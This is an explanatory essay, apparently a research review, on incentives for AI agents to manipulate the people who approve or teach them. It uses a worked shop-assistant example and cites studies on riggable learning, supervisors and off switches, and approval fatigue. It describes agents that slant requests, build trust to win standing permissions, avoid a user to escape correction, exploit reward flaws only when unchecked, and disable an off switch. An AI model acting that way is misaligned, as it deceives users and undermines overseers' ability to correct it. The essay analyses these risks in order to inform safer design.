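*Learning and manipulating learning* makes the same point with the puzzle of two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. An AI has to find out whether people prefer cake or death. It could work out which guard is truthful and then take that guard's answer as final. This process is riggable, because if the AI discovers that the truthful guard would say "cake", and death is easier to supply, it does better by never asking. If the AI instead picks a guard at random, asks at once and accepts the answer, it follows a proper learning process, since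 it can't push the result either way. It may still learn the wrong thing, so a designer has to check accuracy separately.

There are good reasons to let an agent choose whom to ask. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that human feedback is expensive and annotators differ in reliability, so it can help to select the most informative ones. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) gives each teacher an accuracy and a price, and at each step the agent either acts or pays a teacher of its choice for an answer. In a simulated conference recommendation task, this worked better than asking for a fixed period at the start, and choosing particular teachers worked better than asking teachers in general.

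Their agent treats an answer as imperfect evidence about a hidden set of values that all the teachers share and the agent can't change. Its choice of teacher affects how quickly it learns those values, but not what they are. This matches the case of the parents who always agree, except that one of them sometimes misspeaks. It would fit Dana's shop if the deputy wanted the same things as Dana and only knew the invoices better. Freedman and colleagues leave conflicting values outside their framework, so it would not fit a deputy who wanted something else. They also mention three well-known projects in which annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time. Those figures don't separate mistakes from differences in values, and a developer would need to know how much of the disagreement came from each before letting the agent choose whom to ask.

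### Choosing the moment, or never asking

Even if only Dana may answer, her answer can depend on the day. She would choose custom contracts in the week after a supplier's telephone line saved her Saturday trade, but one bill in the week she does her tax return. An assistant that can see her calendar can choose between these goals by choosing when to ask, so the process is riggable, just as it is when the assistant can choose between two people. Always sending the question on the same date removes this choice.

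An agent can also avoid a question altogether. An article on Arbital, a reference site on AI alignment, describes a robot delivering an item that it thinks the user wants either at home (60% chance) or at the office (40%). It adopts the more likely goal and sets off for her home. One route passes the restaurant where she is eating, and if she saw it going the wrong way, she would tell it.

Suppose a delivery to the right place is worth 1. By the robot's present goal, avoiding her is worth 1 and passing her only 0.6, because 40% of the time she would redirect the delivery to the office. The robot would accept a detour that lowers the value by up to 0.4 to stay out of her sight. A robot whose goal was "wherever she wants it" would expect 0.6 from avoiding her and 1 from passing her, so it would accept the same detour to meet her. The first robot replaces its goal when she speaks, while the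 second keeps one fixed goal and treats her remark as information about it. The article also suggests a robot that learns what users think of its methods, since any user would object to being dodged.

### Choosing the question

*Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a bot that earns reward for letting users into the private part of a forum if they know the password. If the bot can only send users one fixed message asking for the password, nothing it does affects who knows it, so the process is uninfluenceable. If the bot can send any message, its best policy is to tell everybody the password and let them all in.

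Dana's assistant could ask her "Would you like one bill instead of five?" or "Do you want to keep telephone support?" Both are fair questions, and she might say yes to both. If a yes to the first sets the bundle goal and a yes to the second sets the custom goal, the assistant chooses its goal when it chooses the question, without having to dictate her answer. The developer could fix the wording for a question that comes up once a year, but that would be much harder for requests about particular contracts, because they have to describe the contract.

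The test also applies to ordinary approvals if the analyst treats each one as setting a small goal. Any wording that changes Dana's chance of saying yes then changes the average goal, so the process is riggable even if the assistant can only inform her. Like the causal diagram, the test doesn't distinguish informing from misleading.

### Choosing which behaviour to observe

The preference-inferring assistant doesn't ask Dana anything, but its actions determine which of her reactions it sees. Suppose she likes half of its changes. On a quiet day, she undoes every change she dislikes, but during stocktaking she has no time to undo any. If the assistant counts every change she keeps as one she likes, it can raise its estimate of how many she likes by acting during stocktaking. It can't do this if it allows for how busy she is.

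| How the assistant reads a change Dana keeps | Average estimate that she likes it, quiet day | Average estimate, stocktaking |
|---|---|---|
| She likes it | 50% | 100% |
| She likes it, if she had time to undo it | 50% | 50% |

The rule in the upper row is riggable. Under the other rule, the assistant learns nothing from a change made during stocktaking, so it has no reason to wait for one.

The argument over whether agents that infer preferences can rig their own learning depends on this rule. *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* argues that the starting beliefs matter little and nearly all the difficulty lies in the rule connecting behaviour to preferences. If the rule is that people ask for what they like, an AI can give someone heroin, observe that they ask for more, and conclude that it is satisfying their preferences. In the comments, the researcher Rohin Shah objects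 that the best policy in a cooperative game like the paperclip one can't rig anything. He argues that because the person's reward is fixed and unknown, the robot must update its beliefs by the laws of probability, so it can't expect its actions to push them in a chosen direction. On his account, rigging requires separate parts for acting and estimating, where the acting part uses information that the estimating part ignores. This describes an assistant that knows about stocktaking but has a scoring rule that ignores it.

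Shah's argument is sound as long as Dana's tastes stay fixed, but he grants that the game must assume some connection between rewards and behaviour. A wrong assumption about how she chooses would still lead the assistant to the wrong contracts, even if it rigged nothing.

Watching Dana for longer wouldn't show the assistant which assumption is right. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that any set of preferences fits any behaviour, given a suitable account of how the person turns preferences into choices. Dana may pay extra for telephone support because she values it, or because she dislikes it and reliably chooses what she dislikes. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help, since the second is about as simple as the first. Someone has to decide how far to trust her choices as a guide to her wishes,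 and build that decision into the assistant.

### An uninfluenceable goal and an influenceable person

An agent can have a strong incentive to manipulate people even if its learning process is uninfluenceable. A comment on *Learning and manipulating learning* describes an agent whose permanent goal is to maximize how much its human teacher smiles. No action can change which goal it learns, so it passes every test above, but it would still gain by drugging the teacher. Dana's satisfaction score has the same problem if the developer makes the formula permanent, because the assistant can still change her taste.

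Carroll and colleagues use "uninfluenceable" for a different condition, which covers this case. They apply it to the person's changing reward function, which must develop under every available policy just as it would if the agent did nothing. Very few assistants that talk to people could meet that condition. Developers who call a system uninfluenceable should therefore specify whether they mean the process that learns the goal or the person it learns from.

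### The right to withdraw consent

Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify at run time "will almost certainly be riggable". The agent's actions can influence whether people modify the process, and so affect the result. *Learning and manipulating learning* counts even "ask your programmer" as riggable. To avoid this, a designer would have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent.

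The right to withdraw consent lets a user modify the agent at run time. Suppose Dana has given the assistant standing permission to switch suppliers, and is thinking of withdrawing it after three months. The assistant earns 6 points a month more with this permission than with plain requests, so keeping it for the other nine months is worth 54 points. That gives the assistant a reason to make the permission look successful, or to keep quiet about a switch that went badly.

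The developer could make the process uninfluenceable by having Dana settle everything on the day of installation, with no way to change it. That would remove the incentive to affect her later decisions, but she would be stuck with any mistakes she or the developer had made. Alternatively, the developer could tell the assistant to treat a withdrawal as evidence about a fixed fact, namely whether the grant suits her. The assistant would then have a reason to heed her, as in the off-switch game. But Dana may withdraw consent simply because she has changed her mind, not because the grant never suited her, and the right to withdraw is supposed to cover that.

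The developer could also classify the grant as a limit on what the assistant may do instead of a part of its goal. The learned goal would then pass the test, but the 54 points would still depend on Dana's decision. Because she can withdraw permission for any reason, the assistant's authority depends on what she decides later, and an assistant that communicates with her can affect that decision. Armstrong and colleagues leave open whether a process could be almost unriggable and still easy to modify while it runs. Until someone finds one, an agent whose permission people can revoke will have some incentive to discourage them from revoking it, and the designer has to keep that incentive small.

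## Comparing pressure at the moment of approval with pressure spread over time

Both versions of Dana's assistant can gain by influencing her. The asking assistant can slant its requests, and the inferring assistant can shift her taste towards bundles. Suppose the asking assistant sends one request like the payroll switch each month and gains 2 points by slanting it. Over $H$ months, it gains $2H$ points, while the inferring assistant gains $3H - 7$ by pushing bundles for a month and then supplying them.

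| Months that count | Gain from slanting requests | Gain from shifting taste |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −4 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 |
| 7 | 14 | 14 |
| 12 | 24 | 29 |

The two gains are equal at month 7, and shifting her taste gains more after that.

The numbers and their common scale are invented, and only the shapes of the two gains carry over to real agents. The gain from slanting requests starts with the first request and grows with the number of requests, while the gain from shifting Dana's preferences starts as a loss and grows with the time that remains. The second gain may never overtake the first. If Dana came to score bundles at 6.5 instead of 8, the shift would add 1.5 points a month and never catch up with the 2 from slanting.

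The scale is a problem because points for completed switches and points for satisfaction measure different things. If the developer doubled every reward and deduction in the asking version, the gain from slanting would become $4H$, which is always more than $3H - 7$, though the assistant would behave exactly as before. Comparing each gain with what honest work earns doesn't settle the matter either, because it moves the month in which the two are equal from 7 to 14. Over a year, slanting adds 24 points to 48, or 50%, and shifting her taste adds 29 to 60, or 48%. An analyst can say when each incentive begins and how it grows, but shouldn't put much weight on the month in which one overtakes the other.

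### Influence that lasts

Localized pressure is an incentive to influence the person at identifiable moments of decision. For example, an agent that slants a request benefits when Dana answers it, and has to slant the next request separately. Diffuse pressure is an incentive to influence the person through many ordinary interactions. Any contract or summary in the month of bundles can help shift Dana's taste, and the agent is rewarded in later months without any particular event triggering the reward.

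It would be natural to conclude that asking produces localized pressure and inferring produces diffuse pressure, but the asking assistant can also invest in the future. Suppose it spends its first month on a harmless request, such as permission to sort Dana's old invoices by supplier. She agrees and is pleased with the result. Sorting invoices isn't a contract change, so it earns nothing, and the assistant gives up the 4 points that a plain payroll request would have earned. But Dana now trusts it, and from then on she approves 70 of every 100 plain requests instead of 40. The gain is

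$$0 + 7(H-1) - 4H = 3H - 7,$$

exactly the same as for the shift in taste.

Every request in this version is honest, but the pressure is still spread over time because the influence lasts, and requiring approval doesn't prevent that. An assistant that infers preferences can also face the kind of pressure found in approval requests. Its gain from flattering Dana in each monthly summary grows like the gain from slanted requests, with no initial loss.

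Winning trust by being useful is usually good. But well-sorted invoices are no evidence that a payroll supplier suits Dana, so the trust they earn leads her to approve more offers without judging them any better.

Something similar may be happening to people who review code written by AI agents. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed such code for open-source projects, covering 11,429 reviews. They approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Over the same reviews, their comments on individual lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The typical submission didn't get smaller, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell.

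Yu and colleagues think habit explains the rise in approval better than well-founded trust, but they had no measure of the code's quality, and all four of the main agents received updates during the period. There is also no sign that the agents were trying to win over their reviewers. The study suggests that approval can rise by about half without a change in how an agent words its requests. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports a similar pattern among users of Anthropic's coding agent. New users let it run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users give it more autonomy as they gain experience.

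### What a reviewer can check

The size of an incentive matters less if someone can catch the agent acting on it. If the developer employs a reviewer to look for manipulation, the reviewer will have different evidence under each design.

| What would help a reviewer | Agent that asks | Agent that infers |
|---|---|---|
| A moment to inspect | Each request, before the action | No moment stands out |
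| A record of what the agent told the person | The text of each request | Summaries, though the contracts themselves may do the influencing |
| A refusal that stops the action | Yes | No, she can only undo it afterwards |
| A baseline to measure against | The true terms of the offer | What she would have liked without the agent |
| A person who knows that the agent wants an answer | Yes | Usually not |

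The asking assistant's reviewer can compare the payroll request with the supplier's price list and see that the fee for correcting a payslip is missing, if the request contains enough detail. Wang and colleagues observe that prompts such as "Allow this action?", with no context, leave people guessing. Even a complete technical description may not help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, points out that a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

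A request also doesn't show the offers the assistant left out. *Reactive Writers* (2026) studied people who wrote with the help of an opinionated AI assistant. The participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had chosen which ideas they saw. Dana's assistant could send honest requests for three suppliers and never mention a fourth. To detect the omission, a reviewer needs a record of what the assistant found as well as what it proposed.

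For the inferring assistant, the useful record would be a history of Dana's tastes, reactions and contracts, which is far more intrusive than a file of requests. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop of 30 experts, who describe a paradox in which tracing an agent's errors requires logs that can become a form of surveillance.

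Dana's refusal of a payroll switch leaves the old contract in place, but it may not settle the matter. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, reports that coding agents are designed to look for another path after a person denies a request. A person who refuses one route to a goal may therefore have to refuse others.

With the inferring assistant, Dana can cancel a bundle, but that doesn't undo the taste it gave her. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found a similar asymmetry on a social media platform. In 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 active US users to X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved users' answers about policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative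 positions, while switching the other way had no comparable effect.

Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activist accounts, which they kept following after it was turned off. The two groups had chosen different feeds before the study, so differences between the people may explain part of the asymmetry. The feed had no detectable effect on which party people identified with.

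The same experiment shows how hard it is to get a baseline. If attitudes follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.12 standard deviations moves someone from the middle of the range to about the 55th percentile, which nobody could spot in a single person. The researchers detected it by comparing two randomly formed groups of about 600 people each. A reviewer who can observe only Dana can't know what she would have come to like without the assistant. But the reviewer can judge a slanted request without that baseline, by checking it against the supplier's written terms.

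Dana knows when the asking assistant wants an answer from her, but she may not know that its question is changing her mind. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* describes two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues while an AI offered biased suggestions. Their attitudes moved towards the AI's position, and most didn't notice the bias or its influence. Warning them about the bias before or afterwards made no difference. Each suggestion is rather like a small request, because the writer can take or ignore it, and people's attitudes still shifted as they made these choices one at a time.

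This makes the trust-building version of the asking assistant hard to review. Each request is accurate, Dana knows that she is answering it, and the assistant would respect a refusal. A reviewer who reads every request finds nothing wrong, because the influence happened earlier, when Dana approved the sorting of her invoices.

### The case that permission gates are worse

An agent rewarded when its proposals go through learns to write requests that people approve, so each request that reaches Dana has been selected for persuasiveness. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) gives some idea of where this can lead. It trained a model to persuade a receiver and rewarded it only for succeeding. The model found effective shortcuts that its designers did not want, and the training could also make it worse at recognising fabricated claims. Telling the model to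 use honest strategies and training it on honest examples first did not reliably prevent this.

The selection is real, but it comes from the reward for execution, and ratings select the inferring assistant's summaries in the same way. The selection is also weak when the approver nearly always says yes. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of prompts about individual actions but reject 39% of the plans it presents. If Dana behaved like those users, slanting a routine request would add at most 0.3 points, fewer than slanting loses, while slanting a plan could add up to 3.9. So the objection is strongest for large, infrequent decisions that people think about, which are also the decisions where a gate is most useful.

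A gate can also shift responsibility onto the person who approves. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure of the wider system. The paper argues that this is unfair if the person had no practical way of acting differently or didn't understand the situation well enough. Dana could have declined the payroll switch, but she didn't know about the fee, and her approval is on record when her staff complain.

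Who takes the blame doesn't directly affect the assistant's reward. But it might affect it indirectly if the developer treated Dana's approval as settling the matter and stopped checking approved requests. The average penalty for slanting would then fall from 1 to 0, and the gain from each slanted request would rise from 2 to 3. The developer can prevent this without removing the gate by continuing to check approved requests. Jenkins and colleagues say that effective oversight requires the power to intervene, enough understanding of the situation, the authority to act, and procedures for putting things right. Dana has the power and the authority, but if the assistant controls what she understands, her approval is weak evidence that the switch was acceptable.

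### The case that inference is worse

When an agent infers preferences, the person may never decide whether to change. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. The assistant was rewarded in training for her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries satisfies her more than reminding her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly but content, and she endorses what the assistant did. Carroll and colleagues ask whether the assistant is aligned with her, given that the earlier Alice would have been horrified.

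*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) argues more generally that a system that aims to fulfil people's intentions can do so by changing those intentions, while people still believe they are in control. In the paper's simulations, the AI was truthful and used no coercion. When it could affect people's values, it changed them drastically, even if its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than the other influences on them. The simulated people were very simple, so the result shows that a weak, steady influence can add up, but not that it does so in a real setting such as a shop.

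The claim that there is no moment of choice is partly right. Dana makes choices, since she can undo any change, but only about contracts that the assistant has already put in place. She never chooses whether to become someone who likes bundles. To object to that, she would have to notice that her preferences were changing, and the autocomplete experiments suggest that she might not.

Dana's endorsement is poor evidence of whether the influence was acceptable. In experiments that The Transmitter describes, people trusted flattering AI answers more than other answers and often called them "objective" or "fair", even when the answers only echoed their own views. But people also endorse changes for good reasons. If Dana learned that a single bill saves her an evening a month, she would be right to prefer bundles, and she would say the same things about them if flattery had persuaded her instead.

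Agents that ask permission have this problem too. After the trust-building month, Dana would endorse her trust in the asking assistant. A change in trust may even be harder to detect than a change in taste. *Optimisation in manipulating humans* describes a hypothetical AI that is supposed to satisfy human preferences but can also alter them. It could turn a person into a fanatic for whichever goal is easiest to satisfy, or into someone who agrees to whatever it suggests.

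The fanatic's goal depends on the details of the AI's reward. If the developer changed Dana's scoring formula so that long contracts became the easiest to score well on, the inferring assistant would push long contracts instead of bundles, and a reviewer could test for that shift. The same test would not detect the trust-building assistant's incentive, because a yes-man is useful under almost any reward. That assistant gains when Dana approves more of everything, which brings her closer to being a yes-man.

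### Conditions that reverse the ranking

If the score covers a year and responds to Dana's current reactions, and she reads the requests and answers each one separately, the inferring assistant gains 29 points in the constructed example, against 24 for the asking assistant. It also gives a reviewer less to check, so inference looks worse by both measures. The table shows how the gains over a year change with the conditions, except in the second row, where only one month counts.

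| Condition | Gain from slanting requests | Gain from shifting taste |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 24 | 29 |
| Score covers one month | 2 | None |
| Developer learns her tastes once and freezes them | 24 | None |
| Dana approves 97% of plain requests | None | 29 |
| Slanting can also win a standing grant | 37.4 | 29 |

A short horizon reverses the ranking because it removes the gain from shifting her taste but not the gain from slanting. It also removes the gain from the trust-building month, which has the same formula as the gain from shifting her taste.

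Freezing the preferences has a similar effect. If the developer scores contracts by the tastes Dana had at installation, a bundle scores 1 even if she grows to like it, and pushing bundles loses the assistant 4 points every month. But Carroll and colleagues warn that a frozen reward can give an agent a reason to keep a person's preferences from changing. Suppose Dana sees a bundle in a friend's shop and begins to want one. If she switched, the assistant's score would fall from 5 to 1, so it would gain 4 points a month by talking her out of it. Learning her tastes again every year might not help, because if the assistant had already talked her out of bundles, she would tell it that she prefers custom contracts.

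Inattention removes both the agent's incentive to slant its requests and the protection that approval is meant to provide. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of them blocked it. The figure was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these results to support its move to automated checks. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual.

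People did better in another experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who decided on actions as they came up approved 40.3% of the overreaching ones they saw. Attention evidently varies a lot with the setting. If Dana approves almost everything, the agent that infers preferences has the stronger incentive to manipulate even over a single month, since flattery gains 1.5 points and slanting gains nothing.

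Inattentive approvals also mislead an agent that learns from them. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. An assistant that counted such approvals as evidence of what Dana likes would become more confident about her preferences as she got tired and reviewed less carefully.

Standing grants can make asking worse on both measures. Suppose Dana would refuse a plain request for standing permission to switch suppliers whenever the price is lower, but would accept a slanted one 30% of the time. The assistant earns 120 points over the year with the grant, and 72 without it if it slants each ordinary request. After subtracting 1 point for slanting the request for the grant, it averages 85.4 points, which is 37.4 more than the 48 it would earn from honest requests. Once Dana has given the grant, the assistant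 makes the later switches without asking, so the reviewer has one message to inspect instead of twelve.

The assistant may not need to slant its requests to get standing permission. In 80 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, people had let the agent act without approval, sometimes because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts per session. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version of its coding agent had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without asking. An assistant with a long horizon can therefore gain by asking about every minor action until Dana clicks "always allow", even though each request is honest and harmless on its own.

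Deciding in advance also seems to protect people less than deciding case by case. In the first randomised sample of the overreach experiment, policies that participants wrote beforehand blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than approvals given at the time. Only 16 of the sample's 94 participants were in the policy group, and the plausible range for the difference is about 10 to 40 points.

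Having many users doesn't change the gain per customer, but it can give a reviewer the baseline that was missing for Dana alone. With thousands of customers, the developer can give a randomly chosen group an assistant that never pushes bundles and compare their tastes with everyone else's after a year. Small effects also matter at this scale, because a shift too slight for any one customer to notice could move a large share of the market towards one supplier.

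Scale makes the asking assistant harder to review in one respect, because a wording that raises approvals from 40 to 43 in every 100 may look harmless in any single request. A reviewer would have to compare approval rates across wordings to find it, but could then read it and check it against the offer. If a comparison of tastes shows that the inferring assistant has moved its customers towards bundles, the reviewer still has to work out which of a year's contracts and summaries caused the change, and whether they informed or misled people.

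## Checking whether training makes the agent act on the incentive

The gains calculated so far are for an agent that follows the best available strategy, but some learning algorithms produce agents that don't pursue a gain, however large it is. So whether Dana's assistant learns to slant its requests or push bundles depends partly on how the developer trains it.

### A refusal as a changed action

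Reinforcement learning normally assumes that the action a policy chooses is the action that takes place. Langlois and Everitt replace this assumption with a rule, $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, which gives the probability that action $a$ takes place in situation $s$ when the agent has policy $\pi$. Without interference, this equals the probability that the policy chooses $a$, but a supervisor, a safety filter or a damaged motor can change it.

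A refused permission is a change of this kind. The assistant's policy chooses to switch the payroll contract, Dana declines, and the action that takes place is keeping the old supplier. Her habits of approving and declining are the rule $P_A$. The rule can depend on the agent's whole policy as well as on the current action, so it also covers a developer who tests the assistant on invented contracts before trusting it with real ones. Kenton and colleagues' redrawn model makes clear that the agent's decision can't depend on the result of the change, so when the assistant writes a request, it doesn't know whether Dana will decline this one.

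Langlois and Everitt define incentives for two ways an agent can get around a supervisor. A learning algorithm has an adversarial state incentive if it prefers policies that steer towards situations with less oversight. It has an adversarial policy incentive if it prefers policies designed to get an action approved in the current situation, for example by adding a false deadline to a request. Neither incentive is possible if the algorithm would produce the same policy whatever rule the supervisor followed.

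### Four algorithms under one supervisor

Langlois and Everitt tested this on a very small problem. The agent first chooses whether to do a task in simulation or for real, and 10% of the time it ends up in the other setting, so that it experiences both. It can then complete the task, exploit a flaw in the reward, or abort.

| | Complete | Exploit | Abort |
|---|---|---|---|
| In simulation | 0 | 1 | −3 |
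| In reality | 2 | 3 | −3 |

Before the agent acts for real, a supervisor runs its policy in simulation. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor forces the real agent to abort.

They trained agents with four algorithms. Q-learning, which the simulated news recommender also used, values an action by its immediate reward plus the value of the best action that could follow. Sarsa uses the value of the agent's next action instead of the best one. Because a supervisor can change that action, there are two versions. Virtual Sarsa uses the action the agent's policy picks, and empirical Sarsa uses the action that takes place. Evolution strategies ignore individual steps, try slightly different policies, and move towards those with the highest total reward.

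Each algorithm ended with the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. The average rewards below follow from the rewards above and the 10% detour. The last row shows a policy that none of the four algorithms learned.

| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, must abort | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, must abort | −2.6 |
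| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, must abort | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |
| (Honest policy) | Reality | Completes | Completes | 1.8 |

Q-learning keeps getting caught because it credits each reward to the action actually taken. When the supervisor forces an abort, the loss of 3 counts against aborting, not exploiting. The estimate for exploiting comes only from the times the agent got through and earned 3. This happened in about one real task in fifteen, because the agent sometimes acted at random during training and so passed the simulated check. Q-learning values reality by the action with the highest estimate there, so it keeps choosing to exploit. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa, given enough experience of every action in every situation, settle on the policy that would be best if nobody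 ever changed their actions. Both started with the honest policy because of how the program broke ties, and training moved them to one that earned far less.

Empirical Sarsa assigns reality a low value because it is usually forced to abort there, so it goes to the simulation, where nobody intervenes. But it compares its available actions by the reward each would earn if carried out, so it never learns to hide the exploit. It has the adversarial state incentive without the adversarial policy incentive. Evolution strategies have both. After far more training than the other algorithms needed, they found a policy that behaves well in simulation, where a check is running and little is at stake, and exploits the flaw in reality.

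A second experiment gave similar results. The agent crosses a grid to a goal and passes a square where a supervisor has a 50% chance of permanently stopping it, unless it has first pressed a button that disables the off switch. Agents trained with Q-learning or virtual Sarsa left the button alone, while those trained with empirical Sarsa or evolution strategies pressed it. Late in training, the virtual Sarsa agents became more likely to press it, which Langlois and Everitt attribute to unstable learning.

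Ignoring changes to its actions can also make an agent perform worse. On another grid, the agent could earn a small reward by drinking whisky, after which 90% of its actions were random. The two algorithms that left the off switch alone drank the whisky, and the two that disabled the switch did not. If a faulty link to a supplier's website turned some of the assistant's cancellations into renewals, an assistant trained with Q-learning would keep cancelling through that link.

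### Why the agents that got caught are easier to correct

Q-learning and virtual Sarsa earned the least reward, but Langlois and Everitt argue that they are the preferable agents. In every check, the supervisor sees these agents try to exploit the flaw in the reward, so it learns of the flaw and can correct it. The supervisor sees the evolved policy complete the simulated task properly and lets it proceed.

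Similarly, in Dana's shop, an assistant that doesn't take refusals into account would keep proposing the payroll switch and openly state the fee for correcting payslips, and Dana would decline 60 times in 100. The developer could tell from these refusals that a reward for lower monthly prices leaves out something Dana cares about. An assistant that has learned to omit the fee would get 70 approvals in 100, so its record would look successful to the developer.

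The argument relies on a supervisor who catches the agent. In the experiment, the check almost never fails. If Dana approved nearly everything, the developer would have few refusals to notice.

### How training records a refusal

Whether an algorithm ignores refusals also depends on what the developer records as the agent's action. Langlois and Everitt point out that Q-learning would have avoided the whisky if the training had recorded the action the agent chose and treated the random replacement as part of how the world responds. The same distinction applies to the payroll request, which earns 10 if the switch goes through. Dana approves the plain request 40% of the time and the slanted one 70% of the time, but slanting it subtracts 1 on average.

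| Recorded as the assistant's action | Estimated value, plain | Estimated value, slanted | The assistant learns to send |
|---|---|---|---|
| What took place | 10 | 9 | Plain requests |
| The request it sent | 4 | 6 | Slanted requests |

In the upper row, a switch is worth 10 whenever it happens, and refusals count as results of keeping the old contract. Slanting the request can't raise this value and subtracts 1 from it. In the lower row, each request has its own chance of refusal, so a wording that lowers this chance is worth more.

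Developers of language-model agents normally use the second kind of record. *Agentic Policy Optimization via Instruction-Policy Co-Evolution* (2025) describes the standard set-up for models that use tools: the model's output is the action, the tool's response is added to the record as an observation, and the reward depends on the final answer. A message saying that Dana has declined would be added in the same way. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) adds that the reward typically arrives only at the end of the run and that later steps are typically not discounted.

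Common training algorithms then make the model more likely to repeat what it wrote in successful runs. *Mind the Tool Failures* (2026) describes two of them, proximal policy optimisation and group relative policy optimisation. The second compares several attempts at the same task. Suppose the assistant makes ten attempts at the payroll task, five with plain requests and five with slanted ones. The plain attempts earn an average reward of 4 and the slanted ones 6, so the group average is 5. Training makes the slanted wording more likely and the plain wording less likely, and the calculation does not include Dana's state of mind.

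Preference optimisation, another common way of training language models, may behave more like Q-learning. It adjusts a model to favour the better of two recorded responses, without live interaction. In *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate*, Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy (2025) apply Langlois and Everitt's model to an agent that advises a group on a puzzle. The group has to choose the fewest cards to turn over to test a rule, and the right answer is A and 7. If the agent suggests turning over an odd number but doesn't rule out the even one, the group may turn over A, 7 and 4, one more card than necessary. They prove that a model trained by preference optimisation behaves as if others would carry out its suggestions unchanged. In their simulated discussions between language models, an agent trained to withstand such reinterpretation of its suggestions helped groups reach correct answers more often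 than the standard agents did.

By that theorem, an assistant trained this way would not adapt its requests to Dana's refusals. But the refusals could still affect training through the ratings. If the people comparing two requests knew which one Dana had approved and preferred it for that reason, training would favour persuasive wording. In Nath and colleagues' data, the simulated group members scored each suggestion as they responded to it.

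Ending a training run at a refusal can also strengthen the incentive to manipulate. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) fine-tuned a policy under an expert who could stop it, ended the run at each stop, and gave no reward or penalty for being stopped. The policy still learned to avoid interventions, and its success rate collapsed, because a run that has ended earns nothing more. Suppose a training run for Dana's assistant contains twelve payroll requests and ends at the first refusal. Winning the first approval is worth 10 points plus about 6.7 from the plain requests that would follow. Slanting that request gains $0.3 \times 16.7 - 1 \approx 4$ points, twice as much as before. The paper's remedy is to end the run at a stop but still count the estimated value of what would have come next.

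A developer can also avoid training the policy directly on interrupted steps. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) does this for drones that someone else may briefly take over. The critic, which predicts rewards, still learns from what actually happened. An earlier step that makes a takeover more likely could therefore still look worse than one that avoids it, which is how empirical Sarsa came to prefer the simulation.

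### A short-sighted learner inside an outer loop

If the developer scores the inferring assistant on one month only, it loses 4 points by pushing bundles, so training should not lead it to change Dana's taste. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, examined whether a learner with such a short horizon does ignore the later gains from this kind of change.

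Krueger and colleagues use the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change in an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm itself causes. A recommender judged on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by learning to predict better, but also by making its users more predictable, either by changing their interests or by driving away the people it predicts badly. The paper calls an incentive present if the behaviour would improve performance, revealed if a learner with enough capacity and training would learn the behaviour more often than chance, and pursued if the learner does it. An incentive that is present but not revealed is hidden. When only one month counts, the incentive to shift Dana's taste is still present, because the shift would raise next month's score, but it ought to be hidden.

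They tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns the agent half a point more now but lowers its reward at the next step by a whole point. Cooperating therefore gives up some reward now for more later, as the assistant does in the month it pushes bundles. Krueger and colleagues gave the agent no credit for future rewards, so it should have defected every time, and with ordinary training it almost always did.

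The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly overwrites the weakest fifth with copies of the strongest fifth. Each learner's training still counted only the current reward. Even so, agents in large populations often learned to cooperate, and did so more when the overwriting was more frequent.

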